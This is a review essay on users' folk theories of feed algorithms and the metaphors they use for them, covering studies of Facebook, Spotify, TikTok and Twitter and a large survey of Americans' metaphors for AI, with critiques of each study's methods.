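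The factors also group words, not people. Amy gives high ratings to all four words because she thinks the News Feed both watches and serves her, while Hugo thinks it does neither. If everyone who accepted "spy" had rejected "butler", the mixed correlations would have been strongly negative, and a single factor running from servant to watcher could have explained all the ratings. So four folk theories need not mean four types of user, because the same person can hold several of them.

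Repeating the analysis, as French and Hancock did, guards against a grouping that arose by chance in one sample, but it does not show that a shared belief produced the grouping. "Spy" and "stalker" are both insults, so people who were simply fed up with Facebook might agree with both. Annoyance alone could then make the two words group together in every new sample.

### Six metaphors from students

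*The text is reading you* (Jones, 2021) took almost the opposite approach. Over two years, the linguist Rodney Jones had university students in Hong Kong and the UK investigate how they and their friends dealt with algorithms. The students interviewed people, kept blogs and met to compare notes. They also picked algorithms that affected their daily lives and drew up "algorithmic inventories" of how people thought each one worked, what "conversational partner" people took it to be, and how people tried to trick it. The two groups exchanged themes over WhatsApp and agreed on six metaphors.

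- Agent: the algorithm has a mind of its own. A Spotify user who was tired of white men with acoustic guitars listened to Jay-Z to change what the software "wanted" to recommend.
- Authority: the algorithm is smarter than we are. One woman preferred the dating site OkCupid to Tinder because she did not trust her own judgement of men.
- Adversary: the algorithm is something to cheat or hack. Some people ran random searches to confuse Google.
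- Conversational resource: people can use the algorithm to talk to each other. A student in Hong Kong, who herself preferred Cantopop, left Spotify playing indie music when she went out, so that a classmate she fancied would see it in his feed.
- Audience: the algorithm watches and judges. One person listened to at least 30 seconds of every song in case Spotify held a quick skip against them.
- Oracle: the algorithm is magic and knows hidden truths. One student called OkCupid her "personal fortune teller".

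The audience resembles French and Hancock's unwanted observer, but some of the students' informants found being watched useful. One student came across a man on Reddit who retook OkCupid's personality test with more careful answers and was pleased when his result changed from "The Playboy" to "The Bachelor".

None of the six matches the transparent platform or the corporate black box, probably because of the students' questions. Someone who is asked what sort of conversational partner an algorithm is will describe a character of some kind, and a person who thinks of the feed as a pipe or a sealed box has little to say. Different questions can therefore produce different sets of theories even if people's beliefs are the same.

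The inventories record the story behind each metaphor. The woman with the Spotify playlist, for example, had a fairly exact idea of what the software would show to whom, which the label "conversational resource" does not convey by itself. The inventories cannot show how common any of the metaphors is, because students talked to people they knew and settled the list by agreement.

The stories also made Jones doubt that the metaphors always express beliefs. One person was happy with a dating app's matches until a trip from Hong Kong to Canada, when the suggestions became less attractive and the algorithm seemed "out-of-whack". A friend suggested, "Maybe you're just more attractive to unattractive Canadians." Jones suggested that treating an algorithm as an authority may be less a belief than a strategy people use differently in different situations. Asked to complete a sentence about the algorithm,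 this person would have described a wise matchmaker before the trip and a broken machine during it.

### From a comparison to a belief

The case for metaphors rests on how badly people answer direct questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, who later collected metaphors for AI, point out that people may treat computers as social beings without realising that they do. When Kempton's informant Bill compared a thermostat to a gas pedal, the comparison was good evidence of his belief, partly because Kempton had spent hours with him and knew what he did with the dial. With only the words "The News Feed is like a spy", a researcher who wants to say what the writer believes has to assume three things:

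1. The writer chose a comparison that fits their idea of the feed.
2. The researcher knows which features of a spy the writer had in mind.
3. Those features concern how the feed works, and not only how the writer feels about it.

The assumption that people choose fitting comparisons is weakest for those who have never thought about the feed. They still have to fill the blank, and may take the quickest answer from the name. "News Feed" already contains a metaphor. *Metaphors and Systems* (Lockton, 2021) lists "feeds", along with desktops, windows and folders, among the computing terms that people hardly notice are metaphors. Someone who answers "a newspaper" may believe that editors select the posts, or may just have noticed the word "news". Khadpe and colleagues mention that YouTube users think of its recommendation algorithm as a "drug dealer", and a person who has heard that comparison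 can repeat it without considering whether it fits.

Ratings help here because people do not have to invent a metaphor, and they can reject one, such as "drug dealer", by giving it a 1 on a scale from 1 to 9. If they accept "drug dealer", "casino" and "slot machine" but reject "librarian", the pattern is unlikely to come from a phrase they happened to remember. But as in the card-sorting interviews, the words the researcher supplies are also suggestions. Someone who had never connected Facebook with stalking may read the word and decide that it fits well.

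Knowing which features a writer had in mind is harder, because every source has so many. A spy works in secret, gathers information, reports to somebody else and belongs to the enemy, and a Facebook user might mean any of these. Even people who design a metaphor carefully can't control which features others pick up. In *Space to Think*, Kendall-Taylor and Haydon (2014) looked for metaphors to help Americans discuss criminal justice reform. One candidate, "Justice Triage", compared the system to an ineffective hospital to explain why it was inefficient, but it also implied that criminals were "sick", which the researchers had not wanted. They were testing it in street interviews, and replaced it with a metaphor about a bicycle stuck in one gear. A researcher who reads thousands of one-word answers can also misjudge which features the writers meant, but has no conversation in which to discover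 the mistake.

Researchers usually clarify the metaphor by asking for a "because" clause, as Cheng and colleagues did. "A spy because it remembers everything I click" expresses a belief about what data the software collects, while "a spy because somebody else is paying it" expresses a belief about whom it works for. The two beliefs are compatible, but the researcher learns something different from each. Other reasons are less helpful. "Because it is always there" could describe a guardian angel as well as a spy. People also usually think of the word first, so they may make up the reason afterward to justify it.

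The answer "a spy because I keep getting ads for shoes" is ambiguous even though it includes a reason. The writer may believe that Facebook tracks which shops they visit online, or that it listens through their phone's microphone. Or they may have no theory of how the ads got there and just want to complain about them. One person in Jones's project thought personalised ads might be useful but felt extremely vulnerable under the algorithm's constant watch. That remark expresses both a belief about what the software does and a feeling about it, and "spy" could summarise either. "Drug dealer" is ambiguous in the same way. It could express the theory that YouTube picks videos to keep people watching, which is partly right, or the speaker's regret about watching too much.

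Researchers have read French and Hancock's results both ways. In the outline for their 2018 panel, which included French and Hancock, DeVito and colleagues wrote that the two had found "operational metaphors" through which users frame the system. They also cited the work there as a study of how platforms are "affectively perceived", meaning what people feel about them. French and Hancock had set out to find attitudes as well as beliefs, so a metaphor that expresses only a feeling still serves their purposes. It becomes a problem if someone reads "unwanted observer" as an account of how users think the ranking works. This difficulty did not arise with Zaltman's technique, because participants chose their pictures to represent feelings.

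A careful question can reduce the ambiguity. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which at least directs people to the system rather than their opinion of it. Follow-up questions help more. An interviewer can ask the person with the shoe advertisements what Facebook knows about them and how it found out. Someone with a theory will mention the shops or the microphone, while someone with a grievance will say they have no idea. DeVito and colleagues, who again included French and Hancock, asked everyone in the card study such questions.

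Interviews take time. An hour with each of the 3,375 people in French and Hancock's first study would have kept one interviewer busy full-time for more than a year and a half. Researchers can compromise by interviewing a small group and surveying a large one. Kendall-Taylor and Haydon tested seven metaphors in 42 street interviews, then put the refined versions to a national sample of 1,200. Lockton also considers collecting people's metaphors a valuable first stage of work with them, because it brings out their different assumptions. A study of feeds could use interviews to learn what people mean by "spy", and then run a survey that offers those meanings separately. If the survey asked people to rate "It records which shops I visit" and "I am sick of its advertisements" alongside "spy", the correlations would show which statement the word goes with.

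## What do people believe about feeds, and when do they change their minds?

In 2015, Eslami and colleagues reported that most of their participants were unaware of Facebook's filter. The same year, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked a larger group of 464 people whether the News Feed showed them every post their friends created, and let them explain in their own words. According to Bucher's summary, 75% said no and only 8% said yes. Some thought Facebook tried to pick relevant posts, and others thought it picked popular ones.

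Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this survey. Bucher takes it to mean that most Facebook users knew about the filtering, while *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) lists it among the studies that found little awareness. Both readings are possible because a person can know that posts are missing without knowing that software selects them. Some people may also have become suspicious only when they read the question.

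Later researchers asked users of Facebook, Spotify and TikTok what they thought the software was doing, not only whether they knew about it. Users repeatedly said that it watches people, rewards activity, serves the company and favours some groups over others, and that they can train it.

### Being watched

Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter every few weeks for posts that combined "Facebook algorithm" with words such as "creepy" or "great". She contacted 47 people who had recently posted one, and 25 agreed to answer three or four questions by email. She asked what had led them to write the tweet, how they thought the algorithm worked and whether knowing about it had changed how they used Facebook. People who tweet about an algorithm have already noticed it, usually because it annoyed or startled them, so her interviews can't show how common their beliefs are.

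Kayla, a 23-year-old student, had posted about being broke and single, cancelled her gym membership, and looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook then suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side. Kayla tweeted that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Shannon, a career counsellor in her forties, usually saw advertisements for wrinkle cream, but after she blogged about Taylor Swift she began to see products for younger people. Both women reasonably believed that the software combined traces of what they did online, but they disliked how it portrayed them. Shannon found the advertisements slightly offensive because they made assumptions about her that she did not like to think were true.

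Spotify users in Costa Rica described being watched in much friendlier terms. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 people in 2018, projecting each person's Spotify account on a screen while the person explained why the recommendations were there. In 2019 they held four focus groups with another 22 people, who drew pictures of how they thought Spotify worked. All participants considered themselves heavy users, and most had been to university.

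Many participants talked about Spotify as a person. They called it "my little buddy" and drew it with eyes, arms and a smile. In this theory, the buddy watches everything you play to work out what people like you enjoy. One participant compared it to a little ghost that tells you it saw what you listened to while driving, suggests a song and disappears. Few people objected to the surveillance, because they thought good recommendations depended on it. Pablo, a 23-year-old engineer, had heard that electronic gadgets listen to people, and found this only "a bit scary". Participants did resent getting too many unrequested suggestions, which made Spotify "the most intense of your friends".

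Siles and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has no history of mass state surveillance and places a high value on harmony within groups. This is plausible, but they interviewed nobody elsewhere for comparison. It may matter as much that Spotify recommends songs, because a wrong guess about musical taste is less hurtful than an advertisement for weight loss. French and Hancock's name for one of their theories, the "unwanted observer", suits Kayla better than Pablo, although both believed that software was observing them.

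### Getting a reward for activity

Most of Bucher's participants had experimented with Facebook to see what made a post do well. Michael, an independent musician, believed that a post would move down the feed and eventually get lost unless it attracted likes, comments and shares within about ten minutes. Nora, a Canadian student, put the limit at five minutes. She posted late in the evening on weekdays other than Friday, and kept other people out of her profile pictures because she thought she got fewer likes when they were included. Kate, who ran a Facebook page for parents in her neighbourhood, used several pictures instead of one. Lucas went out of his way to like and comment on posts his friends cared about because he believed this would put them into more people's feeds.

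These beliefs resemble the Global Popularity Theory from the FeedVis interviews, but add a deadline. Nobody could check whether the deadline was real, because a post with no likes after ten minutes may just be dull, and would have failed even if Facebook had kept it at the top for an hour. Nora also worried that such a system would spread viral videos such as the ice bucket challenge, in which people filmed themselves being drenched for charity, and hide news about the racial conflict in Ferguson, Missouri.

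The belief has persisted beyond the Facebook of 2015. *I Was Told to Come Back and Share This* (2026), a study of people who describe near-death experiences on TikTok, summarises research in which creators tried to stay visible by encouraging interaction and posting rapidly. The belief also broadly fits the ranking formulas companies have described.

Michael followed his theory when he released an album. He picked what he considered the perfect day, chose his words carefully and included phrases such as "this is amazing!" The post brought him 35 plays and no downloads. He still thought he had become better at "playing Facebook's game", but he also suspected that Facebook only showed posts that people had paid to promote. That suspicion could explain any failure of his theory.

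### Serving the company

Some Costa Rican participants who saw Spotify as a buddy doubted that the friendship was sincere. Maria, who called Spotify "he", thought he wanted her friendship for the money and smiled without feeling anything.

Most of this research relies on heavy users or people with a complaint, but Ytre-Arne and Moe, in *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020), analysed Norwegians' answers to open questions in a representative 2019 survey. They identified five theories of algorithms in the media. Some people saw algorithms as practical, while others saw them as confining because they narrow what a person sees, reductive because they treat people too simply, exploitative, or intangible, meaning hard to grasp. The analysis was qualitative, so it indicates the range of opinion in Norway but not how many people held each view.

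Ytre-Arne and Moe studied what people saw as the good and bad consequences of algorithms, so the folk theories they found are mostly judgments, like French and Hancock's "corporate black box". Believing that algorithms are exploitative gives someone no particular reason to expect a holiday photo to do better or worse than a link. But such judgments may affect how people respond politically. Other researchers had argued that people feel "digital resignation", meaning that they dislike having their data collected but have given up hope of preventing it. Ytre-Arne and Moe found that the Norwegians sounded irritated, and thought this irritation had a small but significant potential to inspire political action.

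### Favouring some people over others

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, relies less than Facebook's on who a person's friends are. It chooses videos by how people respond to them, including how long they watch, so users see many strangers and have to guess why TikTok chose them. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) compared the algorithm to a crystal. They argued that it reflects a user's many-sided and changing sense of self, and that users recognise parts of themselves in the people they see, even if the connection is brief. This is similar to the Narcissus Theory, which held that Facebook shows you people who are like you, but it is more positive.

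Other users thought that the algorithm favoured some identities over others. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. The participants believed that TikTok held back videos connected with marginalised groups, defined for example by race, body size, disability or sexuality. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, after a kitchen strainer that lets some identities through and catches others. People who pass through easily have what the researchers call algorithmic privilege.

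Later researchers added to the strainer theory. The Black femme creators in *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, presented at a conference in 2025, described a platform that pushed them into narrow, stereotyped roles. Such a strainer can let a creator through as long as she fits the stereotype. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) describes a similar problem for viewers. It drew on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users, in English and Spanish, and a survey of 59 more. These users had built feeds that affirmed their identity, but violence and stereotypes kept appearing in them. Fallon Parfaite asked in a dissertation how Black users think the For You page interprets their race.

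An individual creator has little chance of testing the strainer theory, because she knows how many people watched her video but not how many would have watched it if someone else had made it. Creators can compare notes, and a pattern across hundreds of accounts would be better evidence than one person's low view counts. But low counts could also come from viewers who scroll past people unlike themselves, and a system that learns from viewers would then reproduce their preferences in what it recommends. In that case the theory would be right about the outcome even if nobody at TikTok had decided to suppress anyone.

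### Training the feed

In the second theory in Costa Rica, Spotify is a machine that improves when people give it the right feedback. People who held this theory drew boxes and circles instead of faces, and called Spotify "a feedback control system" or "a very long code". Juliana, a 45-year-old doctoral student, deleted songs she disliked and described this as training the streaming services she used. She said that after a few years they surprised her less.

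In both theories, Spotify bases its recommendations on what people play and when, their mood, and features of the music such as genre and tempo. In the buddy theory, it combines these to find an average of what similar people like, while in the machine theory it uses them to divide music into smaller and smaller categories until the recommendations suit only one person. The machine theory gives people a reason to delete songs, while the buddy theory gives them a reason to follow recommendations if they want to know what others are playing. Carla, a 52-year-old auditor, did this to keep up with young people.

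Some participants held both theories and switched between them. Siles and colleagues argue that people choose theories partly to express who they are. When one focus group member described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student asked whether that person was an arts major. Another engineer explained that he had taken the phrase "feedback control system" from his field. Profession did not determine the answer, since some engineers personified Spotify and some artists thought of it as a system. But people in a focus group are talking in front of others, and may pick the theory that makes them sound like a good engineer.

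Spotify users in Canada and the United States also thought about their own influence. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* draws on a survey and interviews with 19 of them to identify seven theories under four themes: agency, context, trust and feelings.

Some of Bucher's participants trained Facebook too. Larry hid posts so it would show him more interesting ones. Lena, whose feed was full of conservative news from old classmates, posted more about the Democrats to counter it. Jessa liked contradictory things to confuse the algorithm. Louis, in the Philippines, also favoured confusing it, because he thought of the algorithm as a lotus flower that makes you want more and traps you.

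Platforms provide buttons for hiding a post or asking for fewer like it, which encourages the idea that users can train their feeds. But some TikTok users have had little or no success getting rid of a type of video, even after repeatedly signalling that they did not want it, which researchers call "algorithmic persistence". One possible reason is that the For You page also responds to watch time, so somebody who dislikes videos of road accidents but watches them to the end gives the system contradictory signals. Earlier research asked people how much control they felt they had, whereas *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) aims to measure it. In the FeedVis interviews, the only theories people used to control their feeds involved settings and their own engagement, so if the controls do little, users lose one of the few theories they can act on.

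### A protest against a rumour

On 5 February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon stop showing tweets in reverse chronological order and rank them by relevance to each user. People protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected the tweets from the next few days. Removing retweets and anything not in English left 102,827 tweets from 71,171 accounts. Three research assistants sorted about 10,000 of these by hand, according to the emotion, the type of complaint and any theory of what the algorithm would do. The researchers then used the sorted tweets to train a program that sorted the rest. The program's results were similar, and the figures here come from the hand-sorted tweets.

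About 68% of the tweets were negative, and only 77 were positive. Of all the tweets, 2,321 (23%) contained a theory of the algorithm.

| What people thought the algorithm would do | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 778 | 34% |
| Replace the chronological order | 713 | 31% |
| Make Twitter work like another platform, usually Facebook | 113 | 5% |
| Show what is popular | 270 | 12% |
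| Show what Twitter wants people to see | 266 | 11% |
| Show what it calculates that each user wants | 181 | 8% |

The first three theories, which DeVito and colleagues call abstract, account for 69% of the tweets that contained a theory. People who held them thought of the algorithm as an intruder, and the paper's title comes from a tweet that read "Algorithms ruin everything". The other three theories are operational, because they include some idea of how the algorithm would choose. None was as detailed as the theories from the FeedVis interviews, partly because tweets were limited to 140 characters and the protesters had never used the system they were describing. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that an interviewer's question may lead someone to work out a causal theory on the spot, whereas an angry tweet shows the vaguer idea the person already had.

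The protesters' theories varied with the type of complaint they made. Among people who were angry without giving a reason, 47% had the vaguest theory, compared with 34% of everyone who had a theory. People who named something they would lose, such as following a match or an earthquake as it happened, tended to define the algorithm by what it would replace, and 48% said it would end the chronological order. Of those who accused Twitter of greed, 69% believed the timeline would show what Twitter wanted people to see, compared with 11% across all tweets with a theory.

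DeVito and colleagues think that theories act as frames, so people with more specific ideas of the algorithm have more specific objections. They acknowledge that it could also work the other way round, with people who value live news choosing a theory that explains why they are upset. Sorting the tweets into categories probably produced part of the connection. A tweet saying that relevance just means whatever makes Twitter money is both a complaint about greed and a theory of the algorithm, so it belongs in both categories almost by definition. The link between vague anger and vague theories is more informative, although a person with a detailed theory might still tweet only an insult.

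Twitter eventually added small features to promote relevant tweets, but the overhaul people had feared did not happen at the time. The protesters had reacted to a news report and their own theories about a system that did not exist.

### When the platform changes

The #RIPTwitter tweets cover a few days and mostly come from people who posted once. DeVito's 2021 paper and the dissertation that preceded it follow the same 25 people for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. They were LGBTQ+ adults in the United States, aged 19 to 48. DeVito left out influencers and people who worked in social media. Each week the participants completed a task online. They drew a picture of how their posts reached other people, listed every change they had noticed on social media in the past four years, and wrote a letter to the head of a platform. Afterward, DeVito interviewed each of them by text message for a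 little over an hour on average.

All 25 knew that software affected what people saw, but they differed in how much they thought they knew about it. DeVito distinguishes four levels.

- Basic awareness: the software does something, but the person can't say what. One participant's drawing explained it as "internet magic".
- Causal powers: the software has a definite effect, such as choosing which posts a friend sees and in what order.
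- Mechanistic fragments: several factors influence the choice, for instance the number of likes, the time of posting and how close two people are.
- Mechanistic ordering: the person also has an idea of how the factors fit together. In one drawing, a post that collected likes quickly went to the top of the feed, and any other post went to a niche audience.

She calls people at the first two levels functional theorists and those at the other two structural theorists. The dissertation also had a group in between, whose members explained everything with a single factor, such as what a person had looked at before. So the levels are a researcher's way of dividing a continuum.

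DeVito counted any change that a participant perceived, whether or not the platform had made it, because people act on what they perceive. Every participant had noticed changes to buttons, layouts and other features, and all but three had noticed changes to what the software did. But participants mentioned an algorithm in only about a third of these cases. One had seen reactions to their posts drop over five years and wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" The people in Champaign who thought a friend had stopped posting faced the same choice between a technical explanation and a social one. Users still face this choice when their audience changes, and *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) examines how people on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu explain such changes.

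Functional theorists usually waited to see what would happen, tried things out for an hour or so, and then adjusted existing habits, for example by checking their privacy settings more often. Some gave up. Structural theorists asked friends, read help pages and ran experiments. One recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook treated a "love" reaction differently from a "like". Of the ten participants, three only liked posts from a selected set of friends, pages and groups, three only "loved" them, three reacted naturally and one did not react at all. They recorded how often posts from these sources appeared, and concluded that "loving" posts brought more of them. With at most three people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

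Few people abandoned a theory entirely. One participant believed that the software connected people who were alike. When celebrities and influencers began to fill the feed, this participant kept that belief but concluded that status now counted too, and changed their connections so that the software would not classify them as someone who liked influencers.

### What a platform is for

Participants regarded adapting to a new version of a platform as work. One person's first reaction to news of a change was "Oh no, not again," and another gave each change an hour at most. Whether they thought the work worthwhile depended mostly on what DeVito calls platform spirit, the user's perception of what a platform is and what it is for. People form this perception from the company's stated mission, its past behavior and their own uses of the platform.

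When a change fit the platform's spirit, people at every level generally tried to adapt. When it violated that spirit, most left, or used the platform less if they could not leave. One participant had valued Tumblr as a place to explore sexuality, and left after it banned adult content. The same person disliked how Facebook had come to select what they saw, but stayed and used it less, calling it "the platform everyone hates but everyone uses". Another participant found Tumblr's updates chaotic but kept adapting to them, because they still saw it as a safe place to find a community. The two knew of many of the same changes but disagreed about whether Tumblr had kept its purpose.

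A small group of structural theorists stayed on their platforms and resisted the algorithms. One concluded that Facebook was choosing which friends were worth seeing, and began searching for neglected friends and liking their old posts to signal the opposite. Another asked followers to comment on posts because the platform seemed to favour posts with many comments. They were more attached to their platforms than the others, and relied more on their own observations. Working around the software requires an accurate theory of it, which people who leave no longer need, so people's judgements about a platform's purpose affect how much effort they put into understanding how it works.

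DeVito studied small groups, so her findings describe possible paths but not how many people take each one. The #RIPTwitter protest supports her view that purpose matters, since many protesters objected that a ranked timeline would take away what made Twitter distinctive.

### From 2019 to the sale of TikTok

The 2015 finding that has held up least well is that most users do not know their feeds are filtered. By 2019 everyone in DeVito's group knew that software was shaping their feeds, although she cautions that her study does not cover people who are unaware of it. TikTok users also teach each other. Schellewald (2022), in *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism in the formation and maintenance*, argues that the stories people tell about TikTok's algorithm prompt them to think about it again and help maintain their ideas about it.

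The beliefs about watching, activity and training have lasted better, probably because users keep seeing evidence for them, as when someone watches several cooking videos and then gets more. The beliefs about identity have become more detailed as researchers have interviewed more people who feel left out.

In January 2026 TikTok's US business changed owners, which gave American users a new possible explanation for anything odd in their feeds. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), which used a simulated version of the app, found that pro-China influencers attracted viewers even without an algorithm promoting them, and changed those viewers' attitudes to China. It raises the possibility that the sale could change the algorithm in ways that affect how people engage with such videos. A user who saw fewer of them would not know whether the new owners had changed the ranking, the influencers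 had posted less, or her own viewing had changed her recommendations.

The interviews with TikTok users from 2021 to 2025 took place before the sale, so they can't show which explanation people now prefer. Earlier research on other platforms suggests many will blame the new owners, because people often attribute a change in an algorithm to the whole company. If DeVito is right, what users do next will depend on what they think TikTok is for. A person who opens the app for recipes may put up with a new owner and retrain the feed, while a person who relied on it for political news may decide it is no longer worth the effort.

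## What do people compare AI to, and how is that measured?

French and Hancock collected metaphors for feeds that people had been using for years. Hancock later joined a team that collected metaphors for AI, starting about six months after ChatGPT's release. In the conference version of their paper, from June 2025, Cheng and colleagues analysed about 12,000 completions of the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", written by adults in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024. The team used software to sort the comparisons into themes and to score how human, warm and competent each one made AI appear. Their conclusions about what Americans believe therefore depend on how accurately the software interprets short, hurried and sometimes sarcastic sentences.

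### The question and the people who answered it

The researchers told participants that "some people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts, like AI" and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They said no answer was wrong and explained, "This is not about accuracy as much as understanding how you are thinking." The question was about how AI works, but the explanation also left room for opinions, and participants gave both. One wrote that AI is like a search engine "because that's all it actually is". Another wrote only "taking over jobs".

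Participants then marked which AI products they had heard of or used, from a list of eight names that included ChatGPT, Midjourney and Claude. To measure trust, the researchers asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether AI would produce accurate output, benefit most people and be safe. They also rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to do five things, such as depend on AI's decisions or share their feelings with it.

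The team recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 a month, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Technical problems left gaps in July 2023 and from May to July 2024, so the metaphors cover 12 months. An appendix still counts 846 participants for July 2023, who probably took the survey but left no usable metaphors. Without them, the appendix total would be 12,057 people, close to the 12,066 metaphors the team had before removing suspicious ones.

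Older people were under-represented and college graduates over-represented in Cheng and colleagues' sample, which they call nationally representative. In no month were more than 2.7% of participants 65 or older, compared with over a fifth of American adults, and about two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share. The researchers checked the sample with a weighting procedure, in which answers from under-represented groups count for more, but weighting can't do much about a group that is almost absent. In September 2023, four people would have had to represent all Americans over 64. The paper's percentages for each metaphor are also unweighted, so they describe Prolific users better than they describe the country.

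### Filtering out answers written by chatbots

Paid survey participants can ask a chatbot for a metaphor, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting and added questions to catch inattentive people. They also ran variations of their prompt through ChatGPT 100 times and compared each participant's answer with the replies.

They made the comparison with a language model that turns a sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The team removed the 276 answers (about 2%) whose similarity to any of the ChatGPT replies was above 0.85, leaving 11,790.

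The filter removes answers that resemble ChatGPT's usual ones, even if a person wrote them. It may remove the answer of someone who honestly thinks of AI as a vast library, because ChatGPT says the same, and it will miss an unusual chatbot reply. One answer that passed the filter describes an intricate library whose books change in real time, and develops the comparison over three long, balanced sentences. It reads very much like a chatbot's answer, though a careful person may have written it.

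### From sentences to twenty themes

Next, the researchers deleted frequent words such as "AI", so that the software would not group answers just because they shared those words, and turned the remaining text into vectors. They compressed each vector from 768 numbers to 20 and ran a clustering program, which finds places where many vectors lie close together. The researchers did not have to set the number of clusters in advance, and the program could leave answers unclustered. It put about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters.

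The team then merged the clusters by hand, discussing them until everyone agreed. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". This gave 20 themes. To place the answers that the program had left out, they averaged the vectors in each theme and compared each leftover answer with these averages. An answer such as "a keen intern" could join "assistant" if it was close enough to that theme's average. The counts for the 20 themes add up to 10,629, so about a tenth of the answers still have no theme.

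| Theme | Share | Typical comparisons | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | calculator, engine, hammer | unclear |
| Brain | 10% | external or electronic brain | no clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Google | falling |
| Assistant | 8% | personal assistant, maid | rising |
| Robot | 8% | the Terminator, a warehouse robot | rising |
| Computer | 7% | powerful software | falling |
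| Library | 5% | encyclopedia, librarian | unclear |
| Future shaper | 5% | smartphones, a runaway train | no clear trend |
| Genie | 4% | wizard, fortune teller | no clear trend |
| Mirror | 4% | echo chamber, mimic | unclear |
| Child | 4% | toddler | rising |
| Synthesizer | 3% | painter, quilt | falling |
| Teacher | 3% | professor, coach | rising |
| Friend | 2% | know-it-all friend | rising |
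| Lifeform | 2% | plant, tree | no clear trend |
| Animal | 2% | trained dog, tame wolf | no clear trend |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | ocean, jungle | no clear trend |
| God | 1% | all-knowing deity | rising |
| Folklore character | 1% | fairy godmother, golem | no clear trend |
| Thief | 0.5% | plagiarist, grave robber | no clear trend |

Nearly a quarter of the answers fall under three of the larger themes, "search engine", "robot" and "computer", which compare AI to other computing machines. Many of these answers are probably not metaphors. One person wrote that AI is a search engine because that's all it is, which was a statement of belief about how AI works. A researcher can interpret that answer without a theory of metaphor, but interpreting "AI is like a genie" requires much more guesswork.

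Some answers also ended up in odd themes. "Computer" includes a comparison with a substitute teacher, perhaps because the sentence also mentions technology. "Unexplored realm" includes a tsunami, and "lifeform" includes a winding river. The vector represents the whole answer, including the reason, so two people who choose the same source can end up in different themes. A few misplaced answers matter little in a theme of 1,000, but "thief" has only 57, and some of those, such as "taking over jobs", don't mention a thief. If the sample were representative, even 0.5% would be about 1.3 million of the roughly 260 million US adults, though Cheng and colleagues say it would be millions.

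### "He", "she" or "it"

To measure anthropomorphism, the team used another fill-in-the-blank task, this time for a language model. The method hides the word "AI" in an answer, which leaves a sentence such as "___ is like a wise old friend", and has the model compute how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

human-likeness = ln (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

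If the probability of "he" or "she" is 0.30 and the probability of "it" is 0.10, the ratio is 3. The score is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1, and the answer counts as human-like because the score is above zero. If the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.40, the ratio would be 0.125 and the score about −2.1, which counts as not human-like. The average score was around −2, so the model usually assigned "it" about seven times the probability of a human pronoun.

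The measure mostly detects whether a metaphor compares AI to a person. That is reasonable, but a writer can use such a metaphor without thinking of AI as a person. Someone who compares AI to an assistant "because it can complete tasks that you direct it to" may be thinking only of the tasks. Conversely, another participant described AI as a robot that tries to think but has no feelings, which attributes an effort to think to a machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) avoids a single score by sorting human-like descriptions into several kinds, including those in which AI talks, thinks or figures things out, or is creative. The robot answer would count under thinking.

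The pronouns people use for AI are not a reliable guide to how they see it either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, quotes participants, who could explain whether they considered AI a friend. One wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." Another used "it" throughout, yet called AI better than a real person because it uplifted them and did not judge them.

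### Warm words and cold words

Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how able they seem). To score the metaphors on both, Cheng and colleagues started with 6,180 words that earlier researchers had linked to high or low warmth or competence. They subtracted the average vector of the cold words from that of the warm words, which gave a direction running from cold to warm. An answer's warmth is the cosine between its vector and this direction. They calculated competence the same way.

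If vectors had only two numbers, the warm words might average (0.7, 0.5) and the cold words (0.2, 0.5). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one would give (0.5, 0), which points to the right. An answer at (0.6, 0.8) leans right and would score 0.6, while one at (−0.6, 0.8) leans left and would score −0.6. Real answers score much closer to the middle of the −1 to 1 scale, with monthly averages close to 0.1 for both warmth and competence.

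Nineteen of the 20 themes scored above zero on both warmth and competence. The exception was "thief," which scored positive on competence and negative on warmth. The researchers concluded that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent. Some themes that don't sound positive still scored well, which the researchers explained by what people wrote. For instance, people who called AI a child often described how fast it learned.

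Some individual scores are hard to defend, including several that the paper prints as illustrations. "Shoddy thief" scored as warm and incompetent. Incompetent makes sense, but people wouldn't normally use the phrase for something friendly. "It grinds my gears", an idiom for being annoyed, also scored as warm, as did a technical description of AI as a computer predicting the next word with no understanding. A detective who collects clues to solve a problem scored negative for warmth, as did "a forever friend because they cant get up and leave". The friend's score is easier to defend, since the writer may have been joking.

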